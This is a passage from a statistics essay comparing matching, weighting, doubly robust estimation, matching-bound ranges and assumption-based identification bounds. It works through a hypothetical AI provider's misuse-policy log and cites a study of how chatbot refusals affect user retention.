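This tie-break doesn't help in the worked example, because the log records only the earlier flag and every perfectly matched pair is at distance zero. A larger comparison group helps a little. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes a version of cardinality matching that selects the largest balanced comparison group without requiring equal numbers. Here it would select all 60 previously flagged accounts and 90 of the 140 never flagged, matching the policy group's 40:60 mix. An analyst would still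 have more than 10³⁸ ways to choose the 90. It would be sensible to draw them at random, or to record more history so that some accounts are closer matches than others.

### The margin of error of a matched estimate

According to Rubin, a good design should make the treated and untreated among similar units look as if someone had divided them at random. If they do, luck partly determines which of several similar comparison accounts end up in the matched sample, just as it partly determines which accounts misuse the system in a given month. On this view, the differences between good matchings are due to chance, and the standard error should cover them.

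For one-to-one matching in the worked example, the standard error is about 5.1 points, which includes the variation from choosing the 100 comparison accounts at random. A blind analyst who draws those accounts will get −7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between draws.

Real logs are harder, because a good comparison account may be the nearest match for several policy accounts. Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens derived the standard formula for this case in 2006. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimate is

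V = (1/n₁²) × [Σ σ̂ᵢ² + Σ wⱼ² σ̂ⱼ²],

where n₁ is the number of policy accounts. The first sum runs over those accounts and the second over the comparison accounts. The weight wⱼ is the number of policy accounts for which account j stands in, counting a half if it is one of two matches. Each σ̂² estimates how much outcomes vary among accounts with the same characteristics. Because the formula squares the weights, an account used five times adds 25 times as much variance as an account used once.

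To estimate σ̂², the formula compares each account with its nearest neighbours under the same rule. This requires a second round of matching inside both groups, which is slow for a large comparison group and unreliable for a small policy group. Meng, Smith and Miratrix (2025), in *Variance estimation after matching or re-weighting*, avoid it by looking at how much outcomes vary among the comparison units matched to the same treated unit. They pool that variation into one figure, S², and estimate the variance from outcome noise as

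S² × (1/n₁ + 1/ESS), with ESS = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ².

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted comparison accounts that would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones. The method needs some policy accounts with two or more matches, so it doesn't work with strict one-to-one pairs.

The choice of formula can greatly affect how often intervals contain the true effect. Meng and colleagues simulated about 50 treated and 50 comparison units, with eight matches for each treated unit, so the same comparison units kept reappearing. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 97 percent of the time. Intervals from the wild bootstrap, a leading method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly perturbing the data, were half as wide and contained it 61 percent of the time. When they simulated 25 treated units and 1,000 comparison units, so few matches overlapped, both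 methods came close to 95 percent. A provider with few old-rule accounts is in the first situation and could easily report an interval that is far too narrow.

None of these formulas covers the error that arises because matched accounts are only approximately alike. With k continuous characteristics, this error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/k), so with ten characteristics, halving it could take about a thousand times as many accounts. Meng and colleagues assume that the analyst corrects for this error separately.

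A strict balance limit reduces the problem, but the usual limits may not be strict enough. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) reports simulations of cardinality matching with two limits on the standardised mean difference. With a limit of 0.1, the stricter of the conventional thresholds, the remaining imbalance biased the estimates, and the standard intervals contained the true effect too rarely. With a limit of 0.01, the intervals were wider than necessary.

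### Using every comparison account

One-to-one matching discards half of the comparison group in the worked example, and the analyst then has to worry about which half. Stratification, the method behind the reweighted estimate of −7 points, avoids this by comparing misuse rates within groups of similar accounts, called strata.

Rubin illustrates the method with William Cochran's 1968 analysis of death rates among American men who smoked. Cigarette smokers were younger on average than cigar and pipe smokers. After Cochran split the men into nine age groups, the cigarette smokers' death rate was about 50 percent higher than that of the cigar and pipe smokers. Without the split, the data suggested nearly the opposite.

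The worked example has two strata, previously flagged and never flagged. Stratification uses all 200 comparison accounts, so there is no draw to make. Each stratum contributes the sampling variance of its two misuse rates, multiplied by the square of its share of the policy group:

0.4² × (0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.40 × 0.60/60) + 0.6² × (0.05 × 0.95/60 + 0.10 × 0.90/140) ≈ 0.0020.

The square root is 0.045, so the standard error is about 4.5 points. The 95 percent interval is −7 ± 1.96 × 4.5, or about −15.8 to +1.8. Meng and colleagues' formula gives almost the same answer, with an effective sample size of 191 and a standard error of 4.4 points.

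Stratification therefore removes the 2.5 points of variation between random matchings, which is why the standard error falls from 5.1 to 4.5. (The variances of independent sources add, and 4.5² + 2.5² is about 5.1².) For the worked example, this seems to be a strong argument against choosing pairs at all, since there is little apparent reason to leave out the unused accounts if they are just as comparable as the used ones.

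The interval includes zero, so the provider can't rule out that the policy did nothing. Four times as many accounts with the same misuse rates would halve the standard error and give an interval of about −11.4 to −2.6. The calculation treats accounts as independent. If one operator runs dozens of them, the true uncertainty is larger, sometimes much larger. In one of Kireyev's cells, allowing for repeated users multiplied the standard error by 6.55.

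### Propensity scores and the argument over matching on them

Two strata are easy to manage, but 20 yes-or-no characteristics would produce more than a million, most of them empty. Analysts therefore often use the propensity score, e(x), which is the probability that an account with characteristics x is in the policy group. In the worked example, it is 40/100 = 0.4 for previously flagged accounts and 60/200 = 0.3 for the rest. With more characteristics, the analyst has to estimate the score, usually by logistic regression. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that among accounts with the same true score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution in both groups, so an analyst can stratify on the score alone instead of on all 20 characteristics.

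Rubin describes a study of this kind by the US government's audit office, which compared breast-conserving surgery with mastectomy in about 5,000 patient records. The analysts estimated a score from about 20 characteristics and divided the women into five strata. Whenever a characteristic remained unbalanced inside a stratum, they added terms to the score model and re-estimated it, with the survival data removed. The results broadly agreed with six randomised trials, which had found differences of −1.3 to +1.5 percentage points in five-year survival. The final report omitted the tables that documented the balance.

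Analysts also use the score to form pairs, a practice Gary King and Richard Nielsen objected to in 2019. Wan (2026) summarises their "paradox" in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*: as an analyst discards the worst-matched pairs to get closer to an exact match on the score, imbalance on the characteristics themselves can start to rise, along with bias and dependence on the model used afterwards.

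This can happen because two accounts with the same score can still differ. A month-old account with heavy use and a five-year-old account with an earlier flag might both have a 35 percent chance of being under the new rule. Among pairs like these, a small difference in score is a poor guide to which pair is the better match. Discarding pairs on that basis is close to discarding them at random, which leaves a smaller sample with larger chance imbalances.

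Wan replies that such mismatches are due to chance, not bias. The policy account is newer in some pairs and older in others, so the differences cancel over many pairs. A measure that adds up distances within pairs counts these mismatches as a failure even when the groups as a whole are balanced. Wan also argues that coarsened exact matching, which King and others have recommended instead, has a worse problem. Within a bin, the policy accounts may still tend towards one end, and this difference does not cancel as the sample grows. Narrower bins reduce it but leave few pairs, as in the Chilean data.

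Wan seems to be right about the average over many hypothetical logs. But a provider has only one log, and a chance imbalance on a strong predictor of misuse will still move its estimate. A properly calculated standard error accounts for that, but not for an analyst who tries several models on the imbalanced data and reports the most favourable result, which was a large part of King and Nielsen's worry. Wan's argument also depends on a correct score, while a provider has only an estimated one. It is fairly uncontroversial that analysts should check the balance of the characteristics after matching on the score, and stop discarding pairs when the balance gets worse. The dispute doesn't arise in the worked example, because accounts with the same score have the same history.

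### Combining weights with an outcome model

The propensity score e can also supply weights. Each comparison account gets the weight e/(1 − e), which is 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 for previously flagged accounts and 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 for the others. The 24 misusers among the flagged accounts then count as 16 and the 14 among the others as 6, which makes 22 per 100 policy accounts, and the estimate is −7 again. Weighting depends on the score being right. Another method predicts each account's misuse from its characteristics, and it depends on that prediction being right. A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods and, with enough data, needs only the score or the prediction to be right.

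For the effect on the policy group, it is

τ̂ = (1/n₁) × { Σ [Yᵢ − m₀(xᵢ)] − Σ [e(xⱼ)/(1 − e(xⱼ))] × [Yⱼ − m₀(xⱼ)] }.

Y is 1 if the account misused the system and 0 if it did not, and m₀(x) is the predicted misuse rate under the old rule for an account with characteristics x. The first sum is the difference between the policy accounts' actual misuse and their predicted misuse under the old rule. The second sum measures the model's errors on the comparison accounts, which were under the old rule. Errors on accounts that resemble the policy group get more weight, and the result is subtracted.

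Suppose the analyst uses a poor outcome model that ignores account history and predicts a misuse rate of 19 percent for every account. The first part then gives 15 − 19 = −4 points, the raw difference. The model predicts 11.4 misusers among the previously flagged comparison accounts, which had 24, and 26.6 among the others, which had 14. The weighted errors sum to 0.667 × 12.6 − 0.429 × 12.6 = 3 accounts, or 3 points. Subtracting this from −4 gives an estimate of −7 points.

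Suppose the predictions are right, at 40 and 10 percent, but the analyst wrongly gives every comparison account a weight of 0.5. The model's errors add up to zero in each row, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate, which is still −7. If the predictions and the weights are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is −4 and the method provides no benefit.

Kireyev publishes the full calculation for one real conversation, one of the ten identical requests for a cartoon episode about hypnosis. In his study, being refused takes the place of being under the new rule, and Y is 1 if the user sent another message. GPT-4-Turbo refused and the user left, so Y = 0. The outcome model predicted a 29.3 percent chance that the user would have carried on after an answer. Kireyev averages over all 36,410 conversations in the cell, of which 16.32 percent were refusals, so he divides each contribution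 by 0.1632:

(0 − 0.293)/0.1632 ≈ −1.796.

The negative sign means that this user was less likely to return than the model expected of someone who got an answer. In the one conversation where GPT-4-Turbo complied, the user also left. There the model predicted a 37.1 percent chance of carrying on and a 49.7 percent chance of refusal, and the contribution is

−(0.497/0.503) × (0 − 0.371)/0.1632 ≈ +2.244.

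(Calculating from these rounded inputs gives slightly different last digits.) This contribution is positive because the outcome model predicted too good an outcome for a user who did get an answer, so the estimator reduces the loss attributed to refusals. The average over the whole cell is −13.39 points. Repeating the calculation requires these two expressions, because the formula in the paper's methods section is for an average over all conversations, refused or not.

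The two requests had identical wording, but their predicted chances of carrying on are 29.3 and 37.1 percent, and their predicted chances of being refused are 55.9 and 49.7 percent. The likely reason is cross-fitting. Kireyev splits the conversations into five parts and predicts each part with models trained on the other four, so that no conversation influences its own prediction. Identical prompts in different parts therefore get predictions from different models. The estimated chance of refusal also looks low for a prompt that the model refused nine times out of ten. If the estimate had been 0.9, the answered conversation would have had a weight of 9 instead of about 1, and its contribution would have been about 20. In a cell this large, that would move the overall estimate by only about 0.05 points, but the change would be noticeable for a provider with a few hundred accounts.

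### The choices that remain

Estimators like this one avoid the choice of pairs but require other choices. Kireyev limits the estimated chance of refusal to between 0.02 and 0.98, which caps the weight of any answered conversation at 49. His trimmed version drops the most predictable cases, which lowers the cap to 9. For Claude-1, a model he left out of his main results for lack of data, trimming changed the estimate from −25.1 points to −12.6. Both estimates are defensible, but they apply to different sets of conversations.

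The choice of model can matter as much. Keele and Grieve applied several methods to the heart catheter data and compared the results with those of a randomised trial. In the trial, the catheter raised deaths by 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.1 to +8.5.

| Method | Estimated increase in deaths (points) |
|---|---|
| Regression | 6.3 |
| Weighting by propensity score | 6.1 |
| Weighting designed for balance | 6.2 |
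| Matching | 8.3 |
| Matching, then regression | 7.3 |
| Doubly robust, several learning methods combined | 4.6 |
| Doubly robust, random forest only (targeted maximum likelihood) | 3.8 |
| Doubly robust, generalised random forest | 2.6 |

The last three rows use methods from the family that Keele and Grieve recommend for main analyses, and their estimates range from 2.6 to 4.6 points. In a further analysis, Keele and Grieve used a random forest to find important interactions between characteristics. The estimate was 5.7 points when they also balanced those interactions, and 1.7 points when they both balanced them and added them to an outcome model.

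Keele and Grieve conclude that the simpler methods suffered from models with the wrong shape. They may be right, but the trial is a weak test of this. Its interval contains every estimate in the table, and it counted deaths in hospital, while the other figures count deaths within six months. Keele and Grieve also tried the random forest on its own in the second-last method because the generalised random forest had come so close to the trial. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but Rubin's rule exists to prevent this sort of choice based on results, and a provider would have no trial to guide it.

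Defenders of a single estimate can answer that the analyst should fix these choices in advance as well. This is easier than it sounds when estimating the effect on the policy group, because the formula requires a model of misuse only under the old rule. An analyst can build and test that model, m₀, on comparison accounts while the policy group's outcomes stay hidden. Zubizarreta and colleagues recommend a similar idea from Mike Baiocchi, who uses the unmatched comparison units to learn which characteristics predict the outcome. Fitting m₀ this way is not quite as safe as full blinding, because an analyst who hoped for a large effect could still favour settings that pushed the predicted old-rule rate above 22 percent. Writing down the learning method, the weight limits and the trimming rule before looking at any outcomes would prevent this.

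Even a plan fixed in advance can give too narrow an interval if it treats the estimated propensity scores as known. In *Propensity Score Propagation*, Heng, Shen and Guo (2026) generate many plausible versions of the scores, compute a confidence interval from each, and report the union of the intervals. They also cite recent work showing that inexact matching can invalidate the usual calculations that treat matched data as a randomised experiment. Although they want ordinary confidence intervals, their method still takes the extremes over a set of acceptable analyses. This set is narrower than the set of all balanced matchings because it reflects only uncertainty about the scores.

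Many analysts run several estimators and trust the result more when they agree. Agreement is useful evidence about the things on which the estimators differ, such as the shape of the outcome model, but not about the assumptions they share. In the catheter data, regression, weighting and matching all gave increases of 6 to 8 points, and if Keele and Grieve are right, all of them were wrong for the same reason. Kireyev notes that his own four estimators all assume no unmeasured confounding, so their agreement "cannot vouch" for that assumption. In the worked example, stratification, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all return exactly −7, and random matching does so on average. These estimates and their standard errors would be the same if the provider had chosen its early regions because a fraud ring was active there.

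## The case for reporting the range over all good matchings

In the worked example, two analysts who each choose a matching without seeing the outcomes can still pick different comparison accounts and get different estimates. If both matchings are perfectly balanced, the log provides no basis for preferring one over the other.

Morucci and Rudin (2020) argue in *Matching Bounds* that the provider should know how far apart two such analysts' estimates could be. Their method searches all the matchings that meet stated quality limits and finds the two ends of the matching range, which they call "matching bounds".

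### What the usual standard error leaves out

*A robust approach to quantifying uncertainty in matching problems of causal inference* (Morucci, Noor-E-Alam and Rudin, 2018) describes a routine that most matched studies follow. The analyst sets criteria for an acceptable matching, runs an algorithm that finds one, and computes an estimate and a p-value from the matched data. The p-value is calculated as if the matching were fixed, so it reflects how much the result could vary if the outcomes had been different, but not how much it would vary if the algorithm had found another matching that met the same criteria.

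Which matching the algorithm finds can depend on the order of the rows in the file. If several comparison accounts are equally close to a policy account, simple nearest-neighbour software may take the first one listed. If the log lists accounts by sign-up date, oldest first, the matched group will then consist mostly of old accounts. The standard error of 5.1 points for one-to-one matching in the worked example won't apply in that case, because it assumes a random draw.

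Morucci and Rudin re-ran analyses from ten political-science papers with several matching methods, and the conclusions often changed. In theory, good matchings should agree more closely as the sample grows, but Morucci and colleagues point out that analysts always work with finite samples.

### Hacking intervals

The matching range is a special case of the hacking interval, which Coker, Rudin and King (2018) describe in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*. They want readers of any statistical result to ask whether "another honest researcher", making different but reasonable choices, would reach a different conclusion. A hacking interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that such a researcher could get from the same data. "Hacking" here means earnest work, as in "hackathon", rather than cheating.

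In one of their examples, the prediction is the average outcome of the k most similar past cases. k = 5 fits their data best and gives a prediction of 0.60. If any k from 3 to 7 would have been reasonable, the predictions range from 0.57 to 0.70, and that range is the hacking interval.

Coker and colleagues call this interval "prescriptively constrained" because someone has to specify which choices are allowed. The matching range is one such interval, and its allowed choices are the matchings that meet the quality limits. Coker and colleagues also define a "tethered" interval, which needs no such list. It covers the results of every model that fits the observed data well enough by a stated measure. In some standard settings, the tethered interval is identical to a kind of ordinary confidence interval.

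Coker and colleagues agree that blinding and pre-registration can reduce bias, but not disagreement between unbiased researchers. They admit that their own approach doesn't remove discretion either. Researchers still have to decide which choices are reasonable and defend a whole set of analyses instead of one.

### Searching for the lowest and highest estimates

More than 10⁵⁵ matchings are too many for any computer to check one by one, so Morucci and Rudin write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can often solve such problems without listing every possibility.

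As before, aᵢⱼ is 1 if policy account i and comparison account j form a pair, Y is 1 for an account that misused the system, and n₁ is the number of policy accounts. For one-to-one matching, the program minimises, and then in a second run maximises,

(1/n₁) Σᵢ Yᵢ − (1/n₁) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Yⱼ,

subject to four conditions:

- aᵢⱼ is 0 or 1 for every i and j;
- Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1 for every policy account i;
- Σᵢ aᵢⱼ ≤ K for every comparison account j;
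- the matching meets the quality limits.

The expression to optimise is the misuse rate in the policy group minus the rate among its partners. The policy group's rate is fixed, so the search varies only the partners. Restricting aᵢⱼ to 0 or 1 rules out fractions of a pair. The second condition gives every policy account exactly one partner, so the estimate covers the whole policy group. K is the maximum number of times the analyst may use the same comparison account. If there are fewer comparison accounts than policy accounts, K must be greater than 1, or some policy accounts will have no partner.

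Morucci and Rudin give formulas for several quality limits. A limit on total distance requires Σ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ ≤ L, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two accounts. A caliper sets aᵢⱼ to 0 for every pair that is too far apart, and exact matching does the same for every pair that differs on a chosen characteristic. For balance on a characteristic x, the condition is

|(1/n₁) Σᵢ xᵢᵖ − (1/n₁) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼᵖ| ≤ bₚ.

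With p = 1, this compares the two means. Adding p = 2 and p = 3 also makes the groups similar in how spread out and how lopsided they are. That matters if both groups send 20 messages a day on average but one contains a few accounts that send thousands. The analyst can also limit differences in quantiles, such as the median.

There is no general rule for how strict these limits should be. Morucci and Rudin suggest measuring the quality of a matching from another algorithm and setting the limits perhaps 5 to 10 percent looser than those measurements. If the original matching left a difference of 20 days in average account age, the search would allow differences of up to 21 or 22 days. Without this tolerance, the search could miss slightly worse matchings that any analyst would have accepted. If the original algorithm gives different matchings on different runs, they advise running it several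 times and averaging the quality measurements.

Other versions of the program relax the one-to-one rule. One lets each policy account have several partners and averages over them. This makes the estimate a ratio, but a standard change of variables makes the problem linear again. Another lets the analyst drop policy accounts, but then the lowest and highest estimates may describe different parts of the policy group.

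### The range in the worked example

In the worked example, the two accounts in a pair must either both have been flagged before or both never have been flagged, and the analyst can use each comparison account only once. Of the 60 previously flagged comparison accounts, 24 misused the system and 36 did not. The analyst needs 40 of them, so the matched group must include at least 4 of the misusers and can include all 24. Of the 140 never-flagged comparison accounts, 14 misused the system. The analyst needs 60 of them, which can include from 0 to 14 misusers. In total, the 100 matched comparison accounts can include from 4 to 38 misusers.

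The policy group has 15, so the estimates run from 15 − 38 = −23 points to 15 − 4 = +11 points. Both estimates come from perfectly balanced matchings, but the first would mean the policy cut misuse by more than half, and the second that it nearly quadrupled it.

Few policies could reduce misuse enough to put the entire range below zero with data like these. The policy group would need 3 misusers or fewer instead of the expected 22, a reduction of more than 85 percent. If the new rule had halved misuse in that group to 11 accounts, the range would still be −27 to +7.

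Even a range this wide covers only the choice of matching. Morucci and Rudin assume no unmeasured confounding throughout, so the ends of the range are not identification bounds. An unmeasured confounder, such as a fraud ring in the early regions, could put the true effect outside the range.

### How much the limits matter

The range depends heavily on how often the analyst may reuse a comparison account. If each one can be used twice, the range in the worked example widens to −53 to +15. With no limit on reuse, every policy account can be matched to a misuser with the same history, and the range is −85 to +15. All these matchings are perfectly balanced, so an analyst who reports only the balance limits leaves out a rule that greatly changes the range.

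Loosening the balance requirement has a smaller effect here. If the analyst drops exact agreement on the earlier flag and requires only a standardised difference below 0.10, the stricter of the usual thresholds, the matched group can contain between 36 and 44 previously flagged accounts instead of exactly 40. A group with 36 may have no misusers in it, which raises the top of the range from +11 to +15. The suggested tolerance of 5 to 10 percent of the original imbalance makes no difference, because that imbalance is zero. An analyst who starts from a very well balanced matching therefore has to state the tolerance in absolute terms.

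The range is much narrower if the analyst requires the largest balanced comparison group, which has 150 accounts, instead of one-to-one pairs. This group contains 24 misusers from the first row and between 0 and 14 from the second, so its misuse rate is between 16.0 and 25.3 percent. The estimates then range from −10.3 to −1.0 percentage points, so every acceptable matching gives a negative estimate.

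Someone who saw only the range "−23 to +11" might conclude that the log was useless for telling whether the policy helped, while someone who saw only "−10.3 to −1.0" might conclude that the policy had clearly worked. The second conclusion would be too strong, because the 95 percent interval around the reweighted estimate of −7 includes zero.

Some analysts match each account to several partners or use a method that always returns the same matching. Morucci and colleagues argue that such methods ignore slightly different matchings that are still good and might give the opposite result. This objection is fair when accounts are only roughly alike. It seems weaker in the worked example, where reweighting uses every account and balances the groups exactly.

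### Why not average over the matchings

An analyst could also average the estimates from all the good matchings, which would again give −7 in the worked example. Morucci and Rudin reject this, mainly because a plain average assumes that analysts are equally likely to arrive at each good matching. In practice, the matching depends on which software is popular, how its settings are chosen and how the file is sorted, and nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to these. They add that most standard errors don't account for this source of variation, and that listing all the good matchings would take far more computing than finding the two extremes.

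The extremes need no probabilities. Morucci and colleagues show this for p-values. Write p(a) for the p-value from matching a, and Pr(a) for the unknown chance that an analyst uses that matching. Then

Σ Pr(a) × p(a) ≤ max p(a),

where the sum and the maximum cover all good matchings. If the largest p-value is below 0.05, the average is too, however analysts choose.

Morucci and colleagues call the objection that the extremes are freak results circular, because the analyst has already accepted every matching in the set as good enough. Throwing out a matching because of its result would be like deleting data points that spoil a finding. In the worked example, more than 10⁴⁰ perfectly balanced matchings give the highest estimate, +11. But they make up less than one in 10¹⁵ of the total, so an analyst who drew matchings at random would almost certainly never see one. The probabilities of a random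 draw are also known, because the analyst sets them. The argument against averaging is therefore strong for published studies in which software picked the matching arbitrarily, but much weaker for a provider willing to draw at random.

### A test over all good matchings

Providers will often want to know whether the data rule out "no effect", and Morucci and colleagues extend the approach to hypothesis tests. For yes-or-no outcomes they use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data. B is the number of pairs in which only the policy account misused the system, and C is the number in which only the comparison account did. Pairs in which both or neither did so don't count. The statistic is

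(B − C − 1) / √(B + C).

If the policy makes no difference, B and C should be similar. Values of the test statistic beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level. The −1 corrects for B and C being whole numbers.

The robust version of the test finds the largest and smallest values of this statistic over all good matchings. We can conclude that the policy reduced misuse only if even the largest value is far enough below zero. The square root is hard to handle in an integer program, so the method fixes B + C at some number m, solves the problem, and repeats this for other values of m.

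| Misusers among the 100 matched comparison accounts | Estimate (points) | B | C | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | −23 | 0 | 23 | −5.0 |
| 22, misusers paired together | −7 | 0 | 7 | −3.0 |
| 22, misusers paired apart | −7 | 15 | 22 | −1.3 |
| 4 | +11 | 11 | 0 | +3.0 |

The extremes in the worked example are −5.0 and +3.0. Two perfectly balanced matchings therefore both reject "no effect", one because misuse fell and the other because it rose. The robust p-value for a reduction in misuse comes from the +3.0 and is about 0.999, so the robust test finds no evidence that the policy worked. (The −1 makes negative values slightly more extreme. A symmetrical correction would turn −5.0 into −4.6.)

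The two middle rows of the table use the same accounts, paired differently, and have the same estimate, −7. If the analyst pairs misusers with each other wherever possible, few pairs have different outcomes and the result is significant. Keeping misusers apart leaves 37 pairs with different outcomes, and the result is not significant. The −3.0 is useful only as a limit on what another pairing could have produced. It is not a believable test result in its own right, because getting it requires pairing accounts by their outcomes.

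For numerical outcomes, such as the count of harmful requests per account, Morucci and colleagues use a z-test, which divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error. Both depend on the matching, so the program caps the variation within pairs, finds the largest average difference under that cap, and repeats this over a finer and finer grid of caps.

They try both tests on real data. In a study of smoking and bone fractures among women, they match on age, weight, height and body mass index. Every acceptable matching gives a p-value below 0.01, so the result doesn't depend on which one is chosen. Coker and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of this analysis, conclude that smoking causes fractures. That goes further than the method allows, because differences in exercise or drinking, which the analysts did not match on, could still explain the result.

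In a study of misty weather and bicycle hire in Washington, DC, acceptable matchings with 90 pairs gave p-values ranging from almost 0 to almost 1. With 110 pairs, both extremes had a p-value of 1, and much larger matchings were impossible. As in the worked example, the results varied less when the matchings had to include more pairs.

### Shortcuts and computing costs

The worked example needs no optimisation software, because its only matching requirement is that paired accounts come from the same row of the table. Morucci and colleagues prove that with requirements of this kind, the time needed to find the largest and smallest values of McNemar's statistic grows only in proportion to the number of accounts. Finding the largest value takes three steps.

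1. In each row, leave out surplus comparison accounts, starting with the misusers. The first row has 20 too many, so 20 of its 24 misusers go and 4 remain. The second has 80 too many, so all 14 misusers go, along with 66 others.
2. Subtract the remaining comparison misusers from the policy misusers: 15 − 4 = 11. This is B − C, and no re-pairing can change it.
3. Because 11 is positive, make B + C as small as possible by pairing misusers with misusers. The first row has 12 policy misusers and 4 comparison misusers, which leaves 8 pairs that disagree, and the second row leaves 3. So B = 11 and C = 0.

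If step 2 had given a negative number, step 3 would have put misusers in different pairs, because a larger B + C brings a negative statistic closer to zero. Reversing the choices in the procedure gives the smallest value. When the reversed procedure leaves out accounts, it starts with those that did not misuse the system.

Matching a real log with calipers and dozens of characteristics requires the full integer program, which has one unknown for every possible pair. With 10,000 policy accounts and 20,000 comparison accounts, that is 200 million unknowns. In their replications, Morucci and Rudin had to cut one dataset to a random tenth, about 2,000 observations, because several existing matching algorithms couldn't handle all of it.

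The computation is smaller if an analyst wants only the range of estimates and sets limits only on the balance of the groups. The program then doesn't need to track pairs, so it has one unknown per comparison account, or 20,000 in this case. Morucci and Rudin also mention allowing fractions of a pair, which makes the range much easier to compute. The result may be wider than the exact range but never narrower. For tests on numerical outcomes, Islam, Morshed and Noor-E-Alam (2020), in *A Computational Framework for Solving Nonlinear Binary Optimization Problems*, say that the earlier programs "lack scalability". They instead check repeatedly whether any acceptable matching reaches a given value, using greedy methods, which build up a solution one good step at a time.

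### False alarms and missed effects

A test that has to hold for every good matching might be so cautious that it never detects an effect. Morucci and colleagues checked this on simulated data with a known true effect. A fifth of the units received the treatment, and each unit had 20 characteristics. The true effect ranged from zero to very strong, and they generated 1,000 datasets for each setting. They compared their tests with propensity score matching, matching on the distance between units' characteristics, an optimal matching method and no matching at all.

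When the treatment had no effect, the robust McNemar test raised false alarms only in samples of about 100 or fewer, and its error rate fell as the sample grew. The other methods' error rates rose with sample size, probably because their matchings left some imbalance, and the bias this caused stayed the same while the standard error shrank. The robust z-test did well even with 50 units. When there was a real effect, the robust tests detected it about as often as the other methods, and sometimes more often.

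That last result is surprising at first, because the robust test can't reject "no effect" more often than an ordinary test on any one good matching. It rejects only if the ordinary test would reject on every good matching. It can outperform the other methods only where their matchings fall outside its quality limits. The comparison is therefore partly between strict and loose matching, and an ordinary test on a single matching that met the strict limits might have done at least as well.

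The simulations also used strict limits, because for each dataset Morucci and colleagues chose the smallest tolerance on their grid that still allowed a matching. With 20 continuous characteristics, that probably left few matchings and a narrow range of estimates. A provider that used the conventional threshold of 0.10, or that had only a few yes-or-no characteristics, should expect to miss more real effects. In the worked example, with perfect balance on a single characteristic, the robust test would miss a policy that halved misuse.

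### The search uses the outcomes

Rubin's rule forbids analysts to see outcomes while they choose a matching, and Morucci and Rudin agree that nobody should use outcomes to make matches. But among the matchings that meet the quality limits, their program chooses only by outcomes. An analyst who ran it and reported only the −23 would be doing what Rubin's rule is meant to prevent.

They defend the search as a way to check a result, not select one, and recommend the range as a "robustness check on existing matching results". A provider could have its analyst choose a matching with the outcomes hidden, restore the outcomes, compute the estimate, and only then run the search to see how different the estimate could have been. Because the analyst reports both ends of the range, they can't use the search to pick a favourable matching.

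This answers the objection for the matching, but the analyst still chooses the quality limits and could adjust them to suit the result. Someone who had already seen the outcomes in the worked example could require one-to-one pairs and report −23 to +11, or require the largest balanced comparison group and report −10.3 to −1.0. Both requirements are easy to defend. The provider should therefore have the analyst write down every limit, including the rule on reuse and the size of the comparison group, before restoring the outcomes.

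## The case for bounds from stated assumptions

The reweighting estimate of −7 and the matching estimates, which range from −23 to +11, all depend on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. None of them shows how large the error could be if that assumption fails. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta advise analysts to examine unrecorded differences with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under stated violations of the assumption.

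The economist Charles Manski thinks analysts should keep only the assumptions they can defend and report every effect consistent with those assumptions and the data. This usually gives identification bounds instead of a single value.

### Manski's objection to the usual assumption

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) treats the effect of a policy as a missing-data problem. For accounts in the policy group, the log doesn't record what the outcome would have been under the old rule, just as a poll has no answers from the people who ignored it. Adding more accounts of the same kind doesn't supply these missing outcomes, so the analyst has to assume something about them.

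Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". He uses "incredible certitude" for precise answers that depend on assumptions with little support.

Dominitz and Manski's main example is an American election poll from May 2024. Among those who responded, 54.4 percent supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4 percent. If the people who didn't respond could have held any view, his support was somewhere between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. If they had the same views as those who responded, it was 54.4 percent. A pollster could make an intermediate assumption, such as that support in the two groups differed by at most 5 points. His support would then be between about 49.5 and 59.3 percent, a range too wide to show whether he had a majority.

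Rubin argued in 1977 that assumptions of this kind become safer as researchers record more background characteristics. Manski replies that this may be true in some settings but has no general foundation. The worked example could be an exception to Rubin's claim. Suppose the early regions had the same sort of users as everywhere else, but a more sensitive classifier had monitored them in the past and flagged 40 percent of accounts instead of 30 percent.

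The extra flagged accounts would be milder cases, so flagged accounts in the policy group would be less prone to misuse than those in the comparison group. Never-flagged accounts in the policy group would also be less prone to misuse, because the classifier would have flagged more of the bad ones. Under the old rule, the policy group as a whole would have had the same 19 percent misuse rate as the comparison group. The raw difference of −4 points would then be correct, and adjusting for the earlier flag would make the estimate worse.

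### Starting with no assumption

If we assume nothing about the missing outcomes, the policy group's misuse rate under the old rule could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Its actual rate was 15 percent, so the worst-case bounds on the effect are 15 − 100 = −85 points and 15 − 0 = +15 points.

Dominitz and Manski show that for an outcome between 0 and 1, the width of such an interval equals the share of outcomes that are missing. Here, all the outcomes the policy group would have had under the old rule are missing, so the interval is 100 percentage points wide and always contains zero, however many accounts the provider has. The worst-case bounds therefore can't show that a policy worked, and any narrower answer depends on an assumption.

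### Limiting the difference in misuse rates

A bounded-variation assumption limits how far apart two quantities can be without requiring them to be equal. In each row of the example, the provider could assume that

|P(Y(0) = 1 | Z = 1, x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | Z = 0, x)| ≤ δ,

where x is the account's history. In words, under the old rule the policy group's misuse rate would have been within δ of the comparison group's rate for accounts with the same history. Setting δ to zero gives the −7 again.

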